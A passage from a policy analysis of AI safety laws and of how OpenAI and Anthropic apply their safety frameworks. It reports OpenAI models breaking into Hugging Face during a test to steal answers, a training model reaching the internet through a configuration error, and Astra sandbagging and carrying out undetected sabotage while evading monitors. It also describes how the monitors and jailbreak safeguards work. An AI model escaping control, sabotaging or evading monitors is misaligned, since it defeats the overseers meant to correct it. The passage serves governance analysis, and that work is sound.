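SB 1047 therefore tied its duties to each covered model much more closely than SB 53 does. A developer could presumably have reused much of its protocol from one model to the next, but it would still have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for each model, and that decision could have been legally wrong. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessment of each new model but sets no limit on the risk the developer may accept. The penalties also differed. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30 per cent for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

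Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the veto message, which the committee quotes, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He called for rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep pace with the technology.

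These are mostly objections to the bill's scope. Newsom did not object to requiring developers to write about each model, and his point about high-risk settings if anything supports looking more closely at how each system is used. SB 53 does not really address the first objection. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, so a small company with a dangerous model has fewer duties than a large one. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made this point against SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with powerful models.

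### The case for transparency, and the late cuts

After the veto, Newsom asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on frontier models. In its June 2025 report, the group argued for disclosure because AI developers know more about their models' abilities and risks than anyone else, and a government without this information has to make policy without the best evidence. It compared this situation with that of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The group wanted developers to disclose the risks, the measures against them and how the two relate, and it thought that publishing safety cases would show how companies justify their decisions. It also thought that companies could safely publish general information about risks, but should be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities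 and first warn those who can fix them.

Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds, preferring disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. That argument is plausible, but a duty to publish protects the quality of disclosure only if the law addresses quality. The committee noted that existing model cards vary widely in depth, which can make some models look safer than others, and SB 53 does little to make the cards more consistent.

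An earlier draft of the bill would have required more. According to *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have had to describe their testing and measures "in specific detail" and say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the report on that model would have had to explain why the company was going ahead anyway. To limit repetition, the draft let a developer reuse an earlier answer if its rationale had not materially changed.

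By September lawmakers had removed all of these provisions to meet industry objections. They also dropped the annual independent audits that the committee had proposed starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential. The trade associations thanked lawmakers for changing the level of detail required in the framework, but still opposed the bill unless it was amended further. The working group had wanted outside evaluation as well as disclosure, and Anthropic described the group's approach as "trust but verify". Without the audits, the final law has few ways to verify what developers disclose.

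The July draft of SB 53 required developers to report a loss of control over a model if it caused death, injury or property damage. The final text covers only death and bodily injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This late cut mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener called that a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

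California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. These older laws may give the state more remedies than SB 53, which provides for a civil penalty. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

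### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

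The amendments replaced most of the original text with California's. The version that passed in June required a safety framework but, as the California committee pointed out at the time, no transparency report on each deployed model. The amended Act requires one, with the same contents as California's, and likewise does not define the "substantially modified" model that triggers a report. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shows the remaining differences.

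| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
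| Registration | None | Statement renewed at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Power to make rules | Only on federal substitutes for incident reports | Broad, including new duties to report or publish |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The words "in detail" in New York's law may matter more than the higher fines. The attorney general there could argue that a framework promising only "appropriate safeguards" does not comply, even if the company has kept every promise in it. That argument would be much weaker in California. Large developers will probably use one framework for both states, so New York's wording could raise the standard in California as well.

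New York also has a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, within the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the Act and can make rules. It could define "substantially modified" or decide that a new tool requires a report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks. The article also reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires the independent audits that California dropped.

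### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress has not passed a law overriding these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already displaces state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can override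 state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A federal statute could override SB 53, which provides that it gives way where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

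On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version of the bill that would make federal law a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. The full text is not yet public. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what they will do about AI. Technology companies still want a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December, the head of one of their trade associations warned that differing state rules fall hardest on small firms, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This objection is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against most state AI laws, because the two laws are nearly the same and their heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

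Under a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. New York's duty to describe safety measures "in detail" would be harder to rank against a federal duty worded differently, because how much either protects the public depends largely on what companies write in their frameworks.

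## OpenAI's framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

Critics accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of breaking its own safety framework. Both disputes were about the meaning of a few phrases in a table that sets measures by capability level rather than for particular models. In each case, OpenAI had to decide what the general wording required of a model it had already built.

### High and Critical capability

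The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

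The disputes concern the two cybersecurity rows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The model can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Risk | More attacks of existing kinds; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets round OpenAI's own controls | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |
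| Measures | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a cyberattack without human direction.

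OpenAI chooses the concrete safeguards later, for each deployment. Staff first run automated tests and submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out each way the harm could happen, the safeguard against it, how well that safeguard works and how much risk remains. Staff must also choose a metric for each safeguard and the level it must reach. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users and checking their identity, but OpenAI warns that these are not a checklist. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

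OpenAI therefore specifies measures for each model above the High threshold, but in an internal document. It publishes a summary, usually in the system card, and can redact it. The same process covers significant changes to a released model's features if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". This rule would probably have covered Norrland's decision to let Fjord 3 order DNA.

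The framework lacked even a general standard for Critical models, and the examples in its appendix are for High capability only. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. On the most realistic one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability. It did not regard the results as proof of that capability, because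 the simulated networks had fewer active defences than real ones.

The card describes the safeguards against misuse in detail. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, had a second model check conversations about cybersecurity, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. It also published test results that showed gaps in these safeguards. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught about 78 per cent of the dangerous prompts and 89 per cent of the dangerous answers. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because universal jailbreaks are hard to find and its other safeguards would still detect the people using them.

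OpenAI had much less to report on misalignment. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In a note, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this clearer in later versions.

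Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. It argued that the High classification required the misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that even so, the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the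 wording ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no official finding on the complaint is public. The state's November lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack, which the attorney general called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet decided how precisely a company must follow its own framework.

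### Which reading fits the text?

OpenAI's reading has more support than Calvin allowed. The High row mentions only one risk from a misaligned model, and that risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The measures in a row are presumably meant to address the risks listed there. Another table in the framework covers abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track. The responses in that table probably apply only once OpenAI has found the ability in question, because the entry on undermining safeguards refers to "the discovered capability". This weakens the support that critics could draw from the entry on long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment report on any model that is High in any category.

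The list of measures supports the critics' reading. It contains other conditions, such as "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy to them. The appendix that the list cites is stronger evidence. It gives several arguments a company could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI would have had little reason to include that argument if models without autonomy were already exempt.

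I think the critics' reading is therefore somewhat better, but the choice between the readings matters less than the dispute suggests. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to write a Safeguards Report for internal deployment, in which it could have argued that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, it did not have to write one if the model lacked autonomy. Either way, someone had to establish that the model lacked autonomy. The appendix names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence for this, and OpenAI had no such tests that it considered robust.

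Some evidence in the system card also suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex could act autonomously. OpenAI wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported near-perfect scores on sabotage tasks and warned that these scores might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a major cyberattack alone, and the model failed every challenge in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet accepted substitute tests and expert judgement as enough to rule out autonomy.

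### A vaguer document for regulators

On 28 May OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The highest cyber tier in the new document repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to the model and its deployment, and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the document has no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards during internal use. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory". It gives no explicit criterion for when a model is "substantially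 modified" under California law, and says only that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

The Midas Project would have had a harder case under this document. It could still have pointed out that OpenAI says the two frameworks jointly set out its practices. A knowingly false claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework could also breach California's ban on misleading statements. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the second framework to escape the first, but the more specific promises are in the document that is harder to enforce, as one would expect from SB 53's incentives.

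### Hugging Face and the Critical threshold

The July attack on Hugging Face reopened the argument about autonomy. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and classified as High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They reportedly worked without human direction for days (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, 2026).

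Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model plainly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly answered this in August when he said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated its abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even on the critics' reading, though, the framework may not have required monitoring in that case. It called for misalignment safeguards in "large-scale internal deployment", which it does not define, and a test run might not count as deployment.

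Johnston, Calvin and others also thought that the models might have crossed the Critical threshold, in which case OpenAI had promised to halt development. The incident fits the first part of the definition poorly, because an attack on one company does not show that a model can break into "many" hardened systems, and Johnston conceded that the flaws involved might not cover "all severity levels". It fits the second part better, since that part requires only a novel attack on hardened targets by a model given a general goal. But OpenAI had not defined "novel" or "hardened" precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the attack qualified. It did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, and said that it would publish a technical report after its review.

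### The Astra pause

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached a capability level because it could not rule that out. By that standard, the framework now required OpenAI to halt work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI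 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown.

Whether this was the promised halt depends on what counts as "specifying" a Critical standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or put it in any particular document. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards when it announced the controls, and that compliant work could therefore continue. But a list of controls is a thin standard if it doesn't set the levels they must reach, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework itself before this point.

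On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of other Astra jobs. The company also said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework with help from outside organisations. By then, it was less clear who inside the company was responsible for that work. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

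The large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same post declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI therefore never publicly classified a model as Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate.

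### The basis for releasing Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's argument covered two ways in which the model could cause harm.

The first is misuse by an attacker. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these restrictions also keep some government agencies and businesses from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

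The other is harm by the model itself. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and let models attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI employees could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools.

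According to the card, that monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. But Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in ordinary use. Six days after the release, though, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

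The card describes much of what OpenAI did for Astra, but there is no published Critical standard to compare it with. OpenAI justified the release with the same general test it uses for High models, which is whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Without a separate standard, OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed at about the same time as it decided that Astra had it, though this does not mean that the safeguards were too weak.

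### Rules for training runs

The most concrete rule to come out of the summer is OpenAI's requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model of "Sol capability or higher" has tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. These systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

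OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computing, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A company that monitors this closely therefore bears a cost that its competitors can avoid unless they adopt the same rule.

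There is some evidence that the monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easier test than a new incident because the designers already knew what had happened. But the system was also tested live in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила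 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

At the end of September OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Among other things, a developer should penalise models that cheat in training, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, keep records that nobody can alter, and be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Even complete documentation under the guidelines would therefore not explain why a released model is safe for its users.

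By November OpenAI required a safety review before internal use and another before public release, with different measures at each stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

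Some of the new rules apply to each task rather than each model. According to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. One model might therefore need many justifications. The Insider also reports that a central system called Control Room can stop a task within 35 seconds. The justifications are internal, but OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, access to its models and monitoring systems. ITPro reports that public assessments will follow.

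OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December. It said in September that it was working on a framework to codify its safety case practices, but outsiders still have to piece together its current rules from the 2025 text, the document for regulators, system cards and blog posts.

### What earlier commitments would have settled

If OpenAI had published a rule before February that employees could use GPT-5.3-Codex only with monitoring able to stop an action before it took effect, the argument about autonomy would have been irrelevant. The system card would have shown that OpenAI had broken the rule, because its monitoring worked after the fact. But a general rule for all High models could have done the same if its conditions had been clear. OpenAI had not made clear whether autonomy mattered or how to test for it. No list of measures, general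 or specific, would have shown whether the model had long-range autonomy or whether a monitor would catch a model that tried to evade it.

A list of measures for each model might have done even less in July. One of the models was unreleased, so a list covering only publicly deployed models would have left it out. If the list had covered internal models too, the same people who underestimated this model's capabilities would have written it, and they might well have left out the monitoring. The August rule is better suited to that problem because it applies to a new model as soon as OpenAI judges it at least as capable as Sol, explicitly covers test runs, and does not need rewriting for each release. It still depends on OpenAI's judgement, but comparing a model with a known predecessor is probably easier than deciding whether it can attack "many hardened" systems.

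An earlier standard for Critical safeguards would have made OpenAI's decisions about Astra much easier to check, because outsiders could have seen which controls the company needed before it resumed training and whether it had weakened that standard to release the model. It would not have settled whether the July models were Critical, since that dispute was about the threshold, not the safeguards.

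OpenAI would also have had trouble writing a good standard in 2025. Its framework's example safeguards for High models include giving people a faithful account of the model's reasoning to review. If OpenAI had built its Critical standard around that safeguard, it might have been committed to a measure that Astra had made less reliable. To avoid this, the standard would have had to specify a required result, such as how often monitors must catch a model trying to evade them, and require OpenAI to retest for that result on each new model.

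## Anthropic's change from model-by-model standards to periodic risk reports

Anthropic spent more than two years writing safety standards before its models needed them, whereas OpenAI had no standard for Critical models when it first needed one. In February 2026, Anthropic largely stopped writing standards in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to specify the safeguards a model must have once it reached a given level of ability. The policy now commits Anthropic to report regularly on the risks from its models and the measures applied to each one. These reports mostly describe what Anthropic has already done, and it now promises less about future measures.

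### How the safety levels worked

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level came with measures that Anthropic thought would keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put those measures in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

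From October 2024, the levels referred to sets of safeguards instead of models. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the matching set, which included a deployment standard and a security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of this kind, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures.

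The policy set measures by capability level instead of listing models, much like Norrland's general rule about filters, so Anthropic had to decide which level each new model needed. Anthropic carried out a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold or six months' worth of other improvements had built up. Staff recorded the findings in a Capability Report and, if the model needed stronger measures, a Safeguards Report.

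### What ASL-3 made Anthropic build

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied before. It applied them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was unable to help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not shown that the model could. OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-5.3-Codex nine months later.

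Anthropic had outlined the deployment safeguards in a non-binding plan in October 2024, which remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers. Access controls would decide which customers got looser safeguards. Filters would check requests and answers in real time. A slower monitoring system would scan conversations with a model that uses little compute and examine anything suspicious with a stronger one. Staff would look for successful jailbreaks and retrain the filters against them.

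Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without the policy or something very similar. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required robust protection. Engineers also had to run the filters in production at a tolerable cost, other staff had to deal with wrongly blocked customers and requests for exemptions, and partners who sold the models on other platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had different managers and priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it easier to get them to cooperate.

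Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also wrote that Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for weapons. Karnofsky had written in February that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The precaution therefore looks better justified now than when Anthropic took it.

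The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic focused on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes it hard to copy a large model quickly. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against technically skilled employees who already had access to the weights.

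Anthropic settled part of that question in the month it first applied the standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but anyone relying on the earlier text would have expected more protection than Anthropic had to provide.

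### Risk reports every three to six months

Anthropic replaced its old policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for future abilities | Standards for each safety level | The company's own plans, and a separate account of what the whole industry should be able to argue |
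| If the measures are not ready | No training or deployment | A duty to delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Timing of assessments | After a set amount of improvement in the models | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses in between |
| Measures on existing models | A Safeguards Report when a model needed a higher standard | A list for each model in the periodic report, with a discussion of how well the measures work |
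| Targets for improvement | Mostly the next safety level | Goals in a public roadmap |

A risk report covers every publicly deployed model as of a given date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. The report must present the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, describe the measures applied to it, and state the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

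The policy states that Anthropic will not publish these reports with each new model. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, which can appear in a system card. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

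This rule lets Anthropic decide what "significantly" means, but it deals with one loophole. Suppose a company releases five models, each slightly more capable than the last, and analyses none of them. It has to compare the fifth with the last model it analysed, not with the fourth, so the small gains add up. The rule is less useful when a model becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable. If Norrland had adopted this policy and connected Fjord 3 to the DNA-ordering service in May, it might not have had to publish anything until its next risk report, perhaps several months later.

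Anthropic can also weaken a measure that it has described in a report. It must either keep its practices in line with the description or record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report, and it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. It makes a firmer commitment on biological and chemical weapons, promising to maintain safeguards at least as robust as its old ASL-3 standard, but it has dropped the higher levels, which it had not yet built.

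To avoid repetition, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and must justify each grouping. This is looser than the EU rule, which allows a joint report only if the company cannot explain one model without the others. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment runs to more than 60 pages and concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The part headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about a page. This is sensible if the other models pose the same risks to a lesser degree, but it would be a poor way to assess misuse if one of them had a worse filter or far more users.

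In a policy footnote on how outside bodies might one day regulate the industry, Anthropic goes further and suggests that a developer could provide one analysis for "a broad category of models", with no new analysis for each release. This suggestion does not relax Anthropic's own duty to cover each model in its reports, but it shows that the company does not consider a separate document for every release necessary for safety.

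### Why Anthropic stopped writing detailed standards

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that it cannot predict which measures future models will need. It says in the new policy that a specific list of controls for future levels of ability proved "overly rigid". For each threshold, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that using or stealing its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose the evidence and the safeguards.

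The policy's first year offers some support for this. The 2023 text required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late because staff wanted to improve the tests. It also replaced placeholder tasks that the policy had named for measuring autonomy, and found that it could not reliably calculate the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic concluded that the three-month deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and extended it to six months. The company thought that none of these lapses mattered much for safety. But its review of that year found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which more flexible rules would not have prevented.

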